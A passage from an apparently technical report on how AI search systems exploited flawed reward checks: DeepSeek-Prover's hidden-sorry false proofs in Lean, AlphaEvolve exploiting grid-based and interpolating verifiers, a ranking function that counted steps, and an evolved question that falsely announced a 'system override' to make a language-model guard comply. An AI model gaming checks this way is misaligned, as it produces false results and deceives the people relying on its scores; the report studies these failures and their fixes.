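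This tactic helps people who are still working on a proof. It searches Lean's library for useful theorems, lists suggestions and, if none of them completes the goal, closes the goal with a hidden `sorry`. Lean would normally warn that the proof has a gap. Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, traced what went wrong in version 4.9.0, which DeepSeek used:

1. `apply?` inserted a type of placeholder that Lean reserves for places where it has already reported an error. In this case it had reported none.
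2. The proof also contained a technical error, a mismatch of what Lean calls universe levels. Lean discarded the message about it, because the message contained that placeholder and Lean assumed that the user already knew of the problem.
3. The error still stopped Lean from processing the theorem any further. Lean never added the theorem to its list of proved results, and the kernel never saw it.

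The user saw no errors or warnings, and DeepSeek's checking program treated their absence as success. Zhu reduced the fault to a three-line "proof" of the statement False. Lean's kernel had not accepted anything false, and its developers classed the fault as one in the user interface because nobody could use the supposed theorem to prove anything else.

Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, counted at least three false proofs, one for a miniF2F problem and two for Putnam problems. The effect on the reported scores was small. Forum members checked DeepSeek's 439 released miniF2F solutions, and 438 passed. The one failure was not in the part used for the headline score. The incident is still observed exploitation because training had rewarded the model for a trick that proved nothing. *LeanTree* (2025) suggests that the trick may also explain why DeepSeek's smaller model sometimes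 beat its much larger one on problems involving cardinal numbers, which can trigger the universe error. This explanation is plausible but untested.

A simple check, Lean's command for listing the axioms a theorem depends on, would have caught the false proofs by showing that the theorems did not exist. Two other standard checks, including a program that runs finished theorems through the kernel again, would have missed the problem because there was no theorem to examine. Rute also pointed out that one proof in DeepSeek's paper was valid but proved a mistranslated miniF2F problem. No kernel check could have detected the mistranslation.

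Lean's developers had unknowingly removed the exploited form of the fault in version 4.13.0, before anyone had reported it. Zhu then found a related form that still worked, and they fixed it within three days. Upgrading Lean does not protect a project that looks only for error messages, however. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, used the smaller DeepSeek model in a tree search whose reward combined a language model's judgement with the share of attempts that Lean accepted. A proof counted if it compiled and passed a scan for `sorry`. They then inspected the axioms behind every accepted proof of a Putnam problem and found a hidden `sorry` in some of them:

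| Attempts per problem | False proofs, plain sampling | False proofs, tree search |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4 | 11 |
| 128 | 8 | 19 |

More selection on a flawed score produced more false proofs, as expected. But Vamshi and Yang do not attribute the difference between the columns to tree search, and their method also changes the prompts by asking the model to follow a plan of smaller steps. The table is good evidence that an axiom check is necessary, but weaker evidence that tree search finds more exploits.

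A more recent fault involved a shortcut in Lean, which can settle some questions by running compiled code. This is faster than working through the steps in the kernel, but the proof then depends on an extra axiom that trusts the compiler. In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits described a mismatch between the compiled code and Lean's own definition in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). Under the definition, a slice taken from an extremely distant position in a piece of text was empty, but the compiled code returned the whole text. The company used the resulting contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

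The kernel was again sound, and the axiom list included the extra assumption about compiled code. AlphaProof allows only three axioms, so it would reject a proof that relied on this assumption. Lean's developers merged a first repair about three hours after the report and fixed the remaining mismatch within five days. Trail of Bits found the fault while reviewing code with a language model, and nothing in its account suggests that any agent had exploited the fault to earn a reward.

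A checker also has to confirm that the proof establishes the intended theorem. In the discussion of DeepSeek's proofs, one participant redefined the square root symbol to mean "leave the number unchanged" and then proved that √2 = 2. The kernel accepted the proof because the statement was true under the new definition. A tool called SafeVerify rejected it after comparing the proved statement with a separate copy of the intended one. The Lean community has since released a stricter checker, comparator, which accepts only a conservative set of axioms and forbids the compiled-code shortcut. Lean's own leaderboard for AI systems uses comparator to verify solutions, and people review new problem statements before they join the benchmark.

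### Certifying a proof of 13 million lines

The few-line "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem was a joke about a real formal proof. As Trail of Bits notes, the AI company Anthropic had announced that its language model Claude had completely formalized the theorem in 13 million lines of Lean. Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in the 1990s, but a formal proof lets a computer check every step. Claude is not an AlphaZero-style search agent, but its proof relies on the same kind of check as AlphaProof's reward.

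A reader can trust such a result without reading 13 million lines, because the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones. The reader has to examine only the final statement, the definitions it depends on and the list of axioms. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one sentence: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. The reader still has to account for Lean's conventions. Its natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 1³ = 1³, so a formal statement that did not exclude zero would be false.

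Mistakes in the middle of the proof are less dangerous than in a long proof on paper. If Claude gave a theorem on line nine million a misleading name, a reader could misunderstand that part, but the final result would be unaffected because the kernel uses the theorem's statement, not its name.

Trust in the result also depends on the kernel, which is itself a program. Using two separately written checkers helps, since they are unlikely to share a fault. Trail of Bits calls for more work on alternative kernels for this reason. Even with a certified proof, mathematicians have to read it to work out why the theorem is true and which ideas will be useful elsewhere.

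An exact check guarantees only that an answer is right for the question as written. Mathematicians had known Fermat's Last Theorem for more than 350 years, and thousands of them could recognise a wrong version of it. But FormalMath, one of the collections that Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited, has 5,560 formal problems, and few people will ever compare each one with its source.

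## Testing correctness with finite inputs and numerical checks

Sorting programs don't normally come with a formal proof, so engineers run them on some inputs and compare the results with the right answers. Numerical evaluators check curves and shapes in a similar way, by calculating values at many points, and the result is reliable only if nothing goes wrong between those points. Both methods examine a finite number of cases, although the claim usually covers infinitely many. A finite test can prove that a short sorting routine is correct, but most other problems don't allow this, and AlphaEvolve has found several answers that scored well only because of gaps in the check.

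### How AlphaDev tests a sorting program

Each time AlphaDev adds an instruction, Mankowitz and colleagues run the unfinished program on a set of test sequences and compute a correctness reward by comparing each output with the correctly sorted sequence. For three elements, the test set contains every ordering.

Partial credit matters because almost every unfinished program fails to sort. AlphaDev-S, a variant that replaces the tree search with random edits, runs the same tests and counts the elements that end up in the wrong place. The six orderings of 1, 2 and 3 contain 18 elements. A program that does nothing leaves 6 in the right place. Putting the first two elements of each sequence in order raises this to 8, then ordering the last two raises it to 14, and ordering the first two again gives all 18. The score therefore improves with each of these steps, although only a program that gets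 all 18 right is usable.

Six tests can show whether the program sorts infinitely many inputs correctly, because it only compares and moves values. The inputs (5, 9, 2) and (50, 51, −7) have the same ordering, so every comparison gives the same result for both. The program then makes the same moves and sorts either both inputs or neither.

Allowing equal values raises the number of orderings of three elements from 6 to 13, adding 6 with exactly one equal pair and 1 with all three equal. Suppose a program copies A into an output slot if A < B, and copies B into it if A > B. It finds the smaller of two different numbers, but on a tie it leaves the slot's old contents in place. A program with this flaw could pass tests on all 6 orderings without ties and still fail when values are equal. Ties are harmless only if every step computes a true minimum or maximum.

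The number of possible orderings grows quickly with list length, but for short lists it stays small enough to test every one. Counting ties, there are 541 orderings of five elements and 545,835 of eight. Mankowitz and colleagues released exhaustive tests with their routines for three to eight elements and with their routines for lists of varying length.

The argument fails if the program can compare an element with a fixed number, because it may then treat two inputs with the same ordering differently. The argument also assumes that any two values can be ordered, but floating-point arithmetic includes a special value, "not a number", that is neither less than, equal to nor greater than anything. The tests apply only to the machine code that AlphaDev wrote. Mankowitz and colleagues translated that code into C++ for the LLVM library, and the translation needed its own review.

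### A shortcut that depends on an earlier step

AlphaDev's routine for sorting three elements has 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human version. It saves the instruction with a shortcut that Mankowitz and colleagues call the "AlphaDev swap move".

Call the three elements A, B and C. The routine first compares B with C and swaps them if necessary, so that B is at most C. The remaining steps compute three outputs:

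| Output | Standard routine | AlphaDev |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | min(A, B, C) | min(A, B) |
| Middle | max(min(A, C), B) | max(min(A, C), B) |
| Largest | max(A, C) | max(A, C) |

AlphaDev leaves C out of the first minimum, which is safe because C is never smaller than B at that point. For the input (3, 2, 1), the opening comparison changes the values to (3, 1, 2), and the formulas give 1, 2 and 3. Without that comparison, the same formulas would give 2, 2 and 3, losing the 1 and duplicating the 2.

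An engineer who tested the shortened step alone, on every ordering, would therefore reject it. AlphaDev's tests run the whole program, in which B is never larger than C at that step. Another shortcut, the "copy move", removes D from a minimum in the eight-element routine, where earlier steps ensure that D is at least min(A, C).

These shortcuts also show why incomplete tests are risky. The reward favours short or fast programs, so the agent gains by removing any instruction that the tests don't require. That instruction is unnecessary if the tests cover every ordering, but real inputs may still need it if the tests cover only a sample.

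### Eighty inputs for a data decoder

Mankowitz and colleagues also applied AlphaDev to VarInt, a routine that decodes integers in Google's Protocol Buffers data format. Each byte of an encoded integer holds seven bits of the number and one bit that indicates whether another byte follows, so 300 takes two bytes and a 64-bit number can take ten. AlphaDev was rewarded for correctness on 80 inputs, chosen to cover common uses, and found a decoder shorter and faster than the human one.

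A decoder shifts and combines bits, so the argument about orderings does not apply. A correct result for 300 does not guarantee one for 301, and a 64-bit integer has about 18 billion billion possible values. Even 80 randomly chosen tests are weak evidence against rare errors, because a program that fails on 1 percent of inputs would pass all 80 about 45 percent of the time. Testing common cases makes errors in everyday use less likely but gives little evidence about unusual lengths or damaged data. Passing is also weaker evidence when a search has tried many programs and kept one that passes those tests.

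Mankowitz and colleagues report no fault in the decoder, but they describe no check of it beyond the 80 inputs. The exhaustive tests they list cover only the sorting routines, so the decoder could contain an error that the 80 inputs don't reveal.

### Gaps between the points that an evaluator checks

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner applied AlphaEvolve, which has no AlphaZero-style tree search, to 67 mathematical problems and reported a "cheating phenomenon". One cause was a "leaky verifier" that checked a condition only at separate points instead of across a whole continuum.

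Suppose, for example, that a function must not be negative anywhere between 0 and 1, and the evaluator checks it only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function (x − 0.55)² − 0.001 is positive at all eleven points but negative between about 0.52 and 0.58. A finer grid would catch this function, but a search could then find one with a narrower dip.

AlphaEvolve exploited a similar gap in the problem of finding the fewest triangles a large network can contain if it has a given share of all possible links. Mathematicians already knew the answer, a curve made of arcs that bulge upwards. AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 networks, each giving one point on or above the curve. The evaluator joined the points with straight lines and gave better scores for smaller areas under those lines.

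A straight line between two points on an upward-bulging arc passes below the arc. A network with half of all possible links may contain no triangles, while one with two-thirds of them must contain at least 2/9 of all possible triangles. At 7/12 of the links, halfway between, the straight line gives a triangle share of 0.111, but the true minimum for large networks is about 0.119. AlphaEvolve placed its points so that the lines cut off as much of the arcs as possible, which made the resulting area smaller than the true minimum. Every network it supplied was valid, and the error came entirely from the lines between them.

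Georgiev and colleagues replaced the straight lines with limits that hold for every network. Removing links never creates triangles, so each network's triangle share is also an upper limit on the minimum triangle share at every lower share of links. Adding links raises the triangle share by at most three times the increase in the link share. The evaluator drew a horizontal line to the left of each point and a line of slope 3 to the right. The true curve lies on or below all these lines, so the new score could overstate the area but never understate it. AlphaEvolve then converged on the correct curve.

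The researchers noticed this error because a theorem had already established the minimum. In an open problem, researchers could mistake an impossibly good score for a discovery.

In another problem, the evaluator approximated integrals numerically. AlphaEvolve could propose any function and, according to Georgiev and colleagues, "always eventually" found a highly irregular one that exploited the approximation to get an impossibly high score. The researchers would now restrict it to step functions with fixed step widths. A computer can integrate these with a finite sum, which leaves no behaviour between sample points to exploit.

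They anticipated some other exploits. One problem asks for a polygon in which every corner is the same distance from four others. A search could make the distances almost equal by squeezing corners together, so the evaluator divided the error by the square of the shortest side. With a shortest side of 0.01, this multiplies the error by 10,000. In a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, nearly parallel cylinders could appear to meet very far away, where rounding errors matter more, so the evaluator required every contact to lie within a cube of side 100.

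### Language models inside the evaluator

Georgiev and colleagues also built two experimental games in which the evolved programs could question cheap language models. In one game, a model was given a hidden mathematical function and told not to reveal it. Certain questions led it to state the function anyway, and the best programs became faster at extracting it. The researchers then limited the replies to "yes" or "no". This stopped the model from stating the function, but it still answered many difficult questions wrongly.

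The other game was a logic puzzle with a top prize of $110, in which language models played guards who lied or told the truth according to fixed rules. AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that should always win the top prize, but it averaged only $83 because the models misunderstood its complicated questions. After many rewordings, AlphaEvolve produced a question that falsely announced a system override and ordered the guard to tell the truth, which earned the full $110. Nobody could have detected this exploit from the score alone, because a legitimate solution would also have earned $110.

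### A ranking function that could count steps

An evaluator can also give a program information that makes the task trivial. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-ups in Positive Characteristic* (Bérczi, 2026) describes such a case from algebraic geometry. Shapes defined by equations can have singular points, such as a point where a curve crosses itself. Geometers try to remove these points through a series of changes called blow-ups. To prove that the series ends, they look for a ranking function, which assigns each singularity a value that falls as the process continues and cannot fall forever.

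Bérczi used AlphaEvolve to search for ranking functions in a setting where no general one was known. A simulator applied blow-ups to a set of test singularities and gave each candidate function a list of the singularities' numerical features. The score depended on whether the function's value fell as required, allowing for limited delays.

In the first few runs, candidate functions exploited measures of elapsed time, such as the number of "exceptional divisors" created so far. Blow-ups add these pieces of geometry, so their number grows as the process continues. If each step adds one, a function that returns 1,000 minus this number falls at every step, whatever happens to the singularity. The function looks perfect in a short simulation, but it would fall just as steadily in a process that never ended.

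Bérczi restricted the input to features of the current state and prevented the function from storing information between calls. A further test checked that identical inputs produced identical outputs. This test can detect hidden memory or randomness, but a function that reads a step count from its input would still pass, so keeping time signals out of the input is the more important fix.

One function had no violations on 71 test singularities, but its values were continuous. Continuous values can keep falling without reaching a minimum, as in the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/4, so their decrease does not prove that the process ends. AlphaEvolve then found a function with discrete values that also passed all 71 cases. Bérczi formed a conjecture from it, found a counterexample, and expanded the test set to 100 difficult cases, including counterexamples. A new function passed all 100, but it is still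 only conjectured to work in general.

### Testing on other cases

Counterexamples make a test set stronger, but once they are part of the score they no longer provide an independent test. Designers can keep some cases out of the search and use them only to judge the result. One AlphaEvolve experiment used a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad about covering an n × n grid with rectangles. Georgiev and colleagues asked for a method that worked for every n but scored it only when n was a perfect square, such as 4, 9 or 16. The resulting program was optimal for all perfect squares, but its performance was inconsistent when they ran it on other sizes.

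Designers can also vary the test cases during the search. Many mathematical objects stay the same when their parts are renamed, but a program may work only with particular names. Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, typically scored each candidate on several random relabellings of an object and used the worst result, or something close to it. If the results were averaged instead, a program that succeeds on half of all labellings would get about half marks, but it has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding on all of ten random relabellings.

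Testing more cases does not help if the claim concerns sizes far beyond what a computer can test. In a problem about sums and products of numbers, AlphaEvolve appeared to improve slightly on a known growth rate. The evaluator had calculated correctly, but Georgiev and colleagues concluded that the improvement came from the relatively small sets in the test and would disappear as the sets grew.

### Exact arithmetic, safe rounding and proof

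Ordinary floating-point arithmetic rounds most results, which can change the answer when a condition is only just satisfied. Rational arithmetic avoids this by storing fractions as pairs of whole numbers, so 1/3 remains exactly 1/3, but it is slower. For one problem, Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast floating-point verifier that could accept invalid answers with a slower, more reliable one that used rational arithmetic. A designer can run the fast check during the search and the exact one on the best results. This prevents a false final claim, but the search may still spend time on candidates that the exact check will reject.

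If an exact calculation takes too much computation, the evaluator can use an approximation whose errors can only worsen a candidate's score. Georgiev and colleagues did this for a three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest object that can pass through a corridor with two turns. They divided the object into small cells and counted only those that certainly stayed inside the corridor throughout the move. This guaranteed a volume of at least 1.81, although they estimated the true volume at 1.84. Two earlier designs had estimated volumes of 1.74 and 1.77.

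Dupont and colleagues used the same principle to certify their bound on the exponent of matrix multiplication. Their search adjusted about 7 million parameters with an optimizer that AlphaEvolve had helped to improve. The constraints involve the maximum entropy, a measure of how widely a probability distribution is spread, among all distributions that share certain totals (the marginal probabilities along three coordinates). A numerical solver can find a distribution y whose entropy is close to this maximum, but a value even slightly too low could make false constraints appear true, so they had to replace the maximum with an upper limit.

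The solver's answer therefore comes with a certificate. This is a set of numbers that approximates the logarithm of y at every point as a sum of separate terms, one for each coordinate, plus a constant. Call this sum λ, and let ε be the largest error in the approximation. If ρ is any other distribution with the same totals, its entropy H(ρ) satisfies

H(ρ) ≤ −Σ ρ log y ≤ −Σ ρλ + ε = −Σ yλ + ε ≤ H(y) + 2ε

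The first step is a standard inequality about entropy, and the equality holds because ρ and y have the same totals. The true maximum is therefore at most H(y) + 2ε. Replacing the true maximum with this upper bound only makes the constraints harder to satisfy.

For some geometric problems, a theorem can show that an exact solution exists near a sufficiently accurate approximation. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres that all touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. Its numerical error was small enough for Georgiev and colleagues to prove that an exact arrangement exists. They also found record-setting arrangements of points on a sphere, called spherical designs, with errors below one hundred-millionth. They left the proof that exact designs exist nearby to future work, so those records have only been checked numerically.

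When a claim covers infinitely many cases, the strongest remedy for finite testing is to prove the claim after the search. Georgiev and colleagues looked for small sets that contain a line in every direction, in number systems based on a prime p. They scored each construction on many large primes. For a promising three-dimensional construction, Google's Deep Think system produced a proof and a formula for the set's size, and AlphaProof turned the proof into a form Lean could check. In four dimensions, the proof was too difficult for AlphaProof and the set had no exact size formula to compare with the computed values, so the mathematicians checked the argument by hand.

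## Measuring speed as a reward

Mankowitz and colleagues rewarded AlphaDev for speed as well as correctness, using two signals. One is the number of instructions in the program, which takes almost no computation to count and is always the same for a given program. The other is measured latency, the time the program takes to run on a real processor.

### Instruction count as a proxy

Instruction count is a proxy metric for speed that works well for code without branches. A branch is a point where a program jumps to one instruction or another depending on the data. A routine for a fixed number of elements can avoid branches by using conditional moves, which copy a value only if the last comparison had a certain result. The processor then executes every instruction for every input, so a longer program usually does more work.

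A routine that sorts lists of varying length needs branches. VarSort4 sorts up to four elements, and the human version has separate code for lists of two, three and four. A list of two never reaches the code for three or four, so that code lengthens the program without adding work for that list. Processors also predict which way a branch will go and start executing that path early. A wrong prediction wastes that work, and the instruction count doesn't include the lost time.

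Mankowitz and colleagues checked the proxy with AlphaDev-S, the variant that uses random edits instead of tree search. They had it generate correct programs of different lengths, timed them, and calculated the correlation between length and latency:

| Routine | Branches | Correlation of length with latency |
|---|---|---|
| Sort 3 | No | 1.00 |
| Sort 4 | No | 1.00 |
| Sort 5 | No | 0.98 |
| Sort 6 | No | 0.99 |
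| Sort 7 | No | 0.98 |
| VarSort3 | Yes | 0.65 |
| VarSort4 | Yes | −0.02 |
| VarSort5 | Yes | −0.68 |

Program length does not predict speed for VarSort4. Shorter VarSort5 programs tended to be slower, so rewarding shortness could lead the agent to slower programs.

Instructions also take different amounts of time to run. In a competitive programming problem, AlphaDev found a 29-instruction program that ran 12 percent faster than a 13-instruction program written by a human, because it replaced slow multiplications with additions and subtractions.

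Even in branch-free code, instruction count cannot rank programs of the same length by speed. Ullrich and Hack (2024), in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, used a conventional search to list all 5,602 of the shortest routines that sort three elements using AlphaDev's kinds of instruction. Each has 17 instructions, including those that load and store the data. On an AMD processor, the fastest took 5.8 milliseconds to complete a benchmark and the slowest took 10.9. The slowest had eight conditional moves, while the fastest had six and two more plain moves than the slowest. Plain moves between registers take almost no time because the processor can relabel the registers.

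AlphaDev's routine contains the same mix of instructions as the fastest one but took 6.7 milliseconds, ranking 1,494th among roughly 5,600 routines, so instruction order must also matter. A correlation of 1.00 does not indicate such a wide spread. AlphaDev-S tends to stay close to its starting program, so its sample may have been unusually uniform.

### How the timing service works

For routines with branches, Mankowitz and colleagues rewarded AlphaDev for measured latency. Timing such short programs is difficult because the disturbances can be larger than the differences between programs. Their procedure has five parts, each of which deals with a different problem:

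1. A separate benchmarking service runs the programs on its own machines. On a shared machine, other programs would interrupt the one under test.
2. Each measurement sorts 10,000 random inputs. A single short sort takes only a few billionths of a second, and a program with branches may be faster on some inputs than on others.
3. A counter in the processor records clock cycles instead of seconds. Processors change their clock speed as they run, which would change the time in seconds even if the program did the same work.
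4. The service takes 1,000 measurements and reports the fifth percentile, the value that only 5 percent of them fall below.
5. The measurements come from ten machines during training and from 100 machines for the final comparison. Spreading them out reduces the influence of any one machine, and the smaller number keeps training affordable.

Mankowitz and colleagues chose the fifth percentile because they assume that most timing noise makes programs slower. Interruptions and delays in fetching data add time, but hardly anything makes a program faster than its undisturbed speed. Suppose a program needs 230,000 cycles undisturbed, and a tenth of the measurements include a delay of 100,000 cycles. The fifth percentile stays close to 230,000, but the average rises to 240,000. That error of over 4 percent is about as large as AlphaDev's whole improvement on VarSort3, which was about 4 percent.

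The minimum would also exclude the delays, but it depends on a single measurement. A search that compares many programs would favour any program with one unusually low measurement. The fifth percentile of 1,000 measurements has about 50 measurements below it, so a single outlier has little effect on it.

The final comparison on 100 machines also measures the winning program again, which removes most of the luck that helped it win but not a bias shared by every measurement. The fifth percentile reflects nearly ideal conditions, but a sorting routine in a large application competes with other code for the processor's cache. An agent could in principle exploit this difference by writing code that is fast only when it runs alone, though Mankowitz and colleagues report no such case.

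### Predicting latency during the search

Measuring AlphaDev-S's programs for speed after each edit would have taken far too long, so Mankowitz and colleagues had it minimize program length instead. After training, they timed all the correct programs it had generated and kept the fastest.

AlphaDev avoids most of the measurements by predicting latency. Its neural network makes two value estimates, one for correctness and one for latency, which worked substantially better than a single combined estimate. When AlphaDev finishes a program and the service times it, training adjusts the latency estimate towards the measured result. The tree search uses only the predictions, so AlphaDev measured fewer than 0.002 percent of the programs it generated. For the variable-length routines, where it explored at most 12 million programs, that would be fewer than 240.

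Real measurements correct the network's predictions, as the final result of a game does in chess. The search favours programs whose speed the network overestimates, so those programs are more likely to reach the timing service, which exposes the error. Underestimates are harder to correct because the search tends to avoid programs that the network wrongly predicts will be slow, leaving their real speed unmeasured.

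AlphaDev found faster programs than AlphaDev-S for all three variable-length routines, even when AlphaDev-S started from a correct, nearly optimal program. This fits the poor correlations for branching code, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the two systems also search differently.

### AlphaDev's results and the LLVM library

Mankowitz and colleagues compared AlphaDev's programs with the best human versions. They trained AlphaDev separately for instruction count and for latency, so the two results in a table row may come from different programs.

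| Routine | Instructions, human | Instructions, AlphaDev | Reduction in latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort 3 | 18 | 17 | – |
| Sort 4 | 28 | 28 | – |
| Sort 5 | 46 | 42 | – |
| VarSort3 | 33 | 21 | 3.9% |
| VarSort4 | 66 | 37 | 5.3% |
| VarSort5 | 115 | 63 | 5.8% |
| VarInt | 31 | 27 | 67% |

The variable-length sorting programs became 36 to 45 percent shorter when AlphaDev minimized length, but only 4 to 6 percent faster when it minimized latency. By contrast, AlphaDev saved only four instructions in the VarInt data decoder, but its fastest version took a third as long as the human version and, unlike it, had no branches.

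The C++ translations of the routines for three, four and five elements went into the standard library of LLVM, a widely used set of programming tools. A compiler turns this C++ back into instructions, which can differ from the ones AlphaDev found. For five elements, Mankowitz and colleagues submitted a version based on a 43-instruction program, although AlphaDev had found one with 42, because the longer program led to more efficient C++. Instruction count was therefore the wrong basis for choosing the library's program, even though the code was branch-free.

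Mankowitz and Michi (2023), in *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms*, reported that the library was up to 70 percent faster for short sequences and about 1.7 percent faster for sequences of more than 250,000 elements. Most of the improvement for short sequences came from removing branches, which programmers already knew how to do. The clearest evidence is sort 4, where AlphaDev saved no instructions compared with the best human version, which was already branch-free. The library's previous code had branches, and its sorting time for four elements fell by 57 to 75 percent, depending on the processor and the type of number.

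In a second comparison, Ullrich and Hack's handwritten three-element routine with ordinary conditional statements took 27.7 milliseconds. Another handwritten routine, which the compiler turned into branch-free code, took 6.6 milliseconds, and AlphaDev's took 6.7. On that processor, AlphaDev's new instruction sequence was not measurably faster than ordinary branch-free code. Mankowitz and colleagues credit both the branch-free code and the new "swap move" for the library's improvement, but the swap move saves only one of 18 instructions.

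For long sequences, the library's results varied much more than the announcement suggested. This table gives the change in sorting time for 262,144 elements, where a negative number means faster sorting:

| Processor | 32-bit integers | 64-bit integers | Floating-point numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Skylake | −0.97% | −1.27% | +1.22% |
| ARMv8 | −1.69% | −0.48% | −1.55% |
| AMD Zen 2 | No clear change | −2.78% | −0.80% |

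The published figure of 1.7 percent matches the result for 32-bit integers on the ARM processor. With floating-point numbers on the Intel processor, the routines for three, four and five elements took 61 to 71 percent less time, but the full sort became slightly slower. The speed of a small routine on its own is therefore also a proxy for the speed of the full sort.

### Replies to AlphaDev

Mankowitz and colleagues said their exhaustive search proved that no three-element sorting program has fewer than 17 instructions. Within weeks, *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) presented two shorter programs. One has 14 instructions but repeats some of them in a loop, so it can execute more than 14. The other has 15 instructions and no branches. It uses arithmetic on comparison results to look up each element's destination in a small table.

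The original claim holds for a narrower set of programs. Ullrich and Hack confirmed that 17 instructions is the minimum for branch-free programs built from comparisons, moves and conditional moves, and showed that sort 4 needs at least 28 under the same restriction. Restricting the instructions made AlphaDev's search manageable but also ruled out Neri's solutions.

Neri also wrote a simple C++ routine that recent compilers turn into 18 instructions. AlphaDev's routine has fewer instructions, but it took 6 to 29 percent longer to run than Neri's in tests with two compilers on several machines. On the same AMD chip, the difference was 7 percent with one compiler and 25 percent with the other.

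Ullrich and Hack tested three-element routines on their own and as part of two complete sorting methods. Their times, in milliseconds, put the routines in a different order each time:

| Three-element routine | On its own | In quicksort | In mergesort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best from Ullrich and Hack's search | 5.8 | 759 | 1,223 |
| AlphaDev | 6.7 | 787 | 1,297 |
| Best of Neri's | 7.1 | 776 | 1,220 |
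| Handwritten, branch-free | 6.6 | 778 | 1,318 |
| Handwritten, with conditional statements | 27.7 | 829 | 1,362 |

When the routines were timed on their own, Neri's fastest was an 18-instruction version, which was slower than AlphaDev's, the reverse of Neri's result. Inside both sorting methods, Neri's fastest was the 15-instruction version with the lookup table, which was faster than AlphaDev's. The routine with conditional statements was four times slower than AlphaDev's on its own but only 5 percent slower inside either method. Ullrich and Hack's entry has an advantage in this table because they picked the fastest of thousands of routines in each test, so some of its lead may be luck.

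Results also vary by processor. *Faster Sorting Beyond DeepMind's AlphaDev* (2023), a report in which the company mimicry promotes its own software, describes a nine-instruction routine that handles several numbers at once. The routine took 13 to 41 percent less time than AlphaDev's on three types of processor, but 9 percent longer on a fourth, AMD's Zen+, which is slow at loading part of a group of numbers. On Ullrich and Hack's newer AMD chip, mimicry's best three-element routine was also slower, taking 8.0 milliseconds compared with 6.7 for AlphaDev's.

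The choice of baseline and input can make the same AlphaDev routines look much more valuable. Aly, Jensen and ElAarag (2025) report that the routines made quicksort 1.5 times as fast on some arrays, but those arrays were already sorted and the comparison was with a classical quicksort.

These disagreements show that latency measured on one benchmark is a proxy for speed elsewhere, and that differences of a few percent may disappear when the processor, compiler or surrounding program changes. They do not show that AlphaDev exploited its timing service.

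### AlphaTensor's reward for running time

AlphaTensor normally minimizes the number of multiplications, and Fawzi and colleagues also trained it to find methods that run fast on a particular chip. They used two chips, Nvidia's V100 graphics processor and Google's TPU v2. The task was to multiply two matrices with 8,192 rows and columns, each cut into a 4-by-4 grid of blocks. When a game ended with a correct method, AlphaTensor received an extra reward:

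extra reward = 5 × (baseline time / method's time − 0.8)

The baseline was Strassen's method applied twice. A method that matches its speed earns 1 extra point, and one with a time ratio of 1.1 earns 1.5. Since every multiplication still subtracts one point, the time ratio must rise by 0.2 to offset one more multiplication. Fawzi and colleagues added the speed reward only late in training, once AlphaTensor was finding methods with few multiplications. As in AlphaDev, the search used predicted timings, and the real timings came at the end of a game.

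The first timing procedure followed the usual advice for Python programs, which is to run the code many times, repeat the whole test and keep the lowest time. When it was applied repeatedly to a single method, the estimated advantage over the baseline ranged from 4 to 11.6 percent, mainly because the graphics processor's clock speed kept changing. AlphaDev's timing service avoided this problem by counting cycles.

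Fawzi and colleagues instead timed the baseline immediately after each method, when the clock speed was likely to be similar, and used the ratio of the two times. They did this four times and took the median. They also measured the most promising methods on more machines:

| Methods that ranked above | Machines used |
|---|---|
| 75% of earlier methods | 2 |
| 90% of earlier methods | 5 |
| 95% of earlier methods | 17 |

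Extra measurements are most useful for the methods with the best scores, because those methods are also the most likely to have had lucky timings. The published results used a fixed clock speed for the graphics processor and the median of 200 repeats. Repeated estimates of how much faster Strassen's method was than standard multiplication then ranged only from 4.15 to 4.3 percent.

At the size used in training, AlphaTensor's methods were 8.5 percent faster than standard multiplication on the V100 and 10.3 percent faster on the TPU, according to *Optimizing Matrix Multiplication*, an online explainer. Google DeepMind advertised gains of 10 to 20 percent. On the TPU, the gains carried over to larger matrices and often grew, but training for the intended size still helped. The table gives the speed-up over standard multiplication:

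| Matrix size | Strassen's method, applied twice | AlphaTensor, trained at 8,192 | AlphaTensor, trained at 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 6.6% | 10.3% | 9.0% |
| 16,384 | 7.2% | 11.2% | 13.5% |
| 20,480 | 8.4% | 13.9% | 15.8% |

Fawzi and colleagues tested each method on both chips and found that a method trained for one did not perform as well on the other.

The reward also depended on the compiler. AlphaTensor's fast methods took less time than Strassen's because the compiler, XLA, could combine their operations into efficient groups, even though they use as many multiplications and more additions. A LessWrong commenter, in *Discovering novel algorithms with AlphaTensor*, suspected that the V100 result was mostly a quirk of XLA. Fawzi and colleagues acknowledge that handwritten code can often beat the compiler's output, so the ranking of methods might change if engineers wrote each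 one by hand.

Their timings also leave out the work of cutting the matrices into blocks and reassembling the result. They argue that this step could take almost no time in a handwritten version. Standard multiplication doesn't need the step, so anyone who ran the compiled version as it stood would get a smaller speedup than the published one.

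## Turning a bitrate limit into a win or a loss

AlphaDev and AlphaTensor had to produce a correct result before its speed mattered. In video compression, every choice of settings produces a playable video, and the difficulty is staying within a size limit. MuZero-RC tries to maximize picture quality within that limit. Using picture quality minus a penalty for size as the reward would require the designer to decide how much quality each extra bit is worth. Mandhane and colleagues avoided that decision by comparing each attempt with the agent's earlier attempts at the same video.

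### Choosing a setting for each frame

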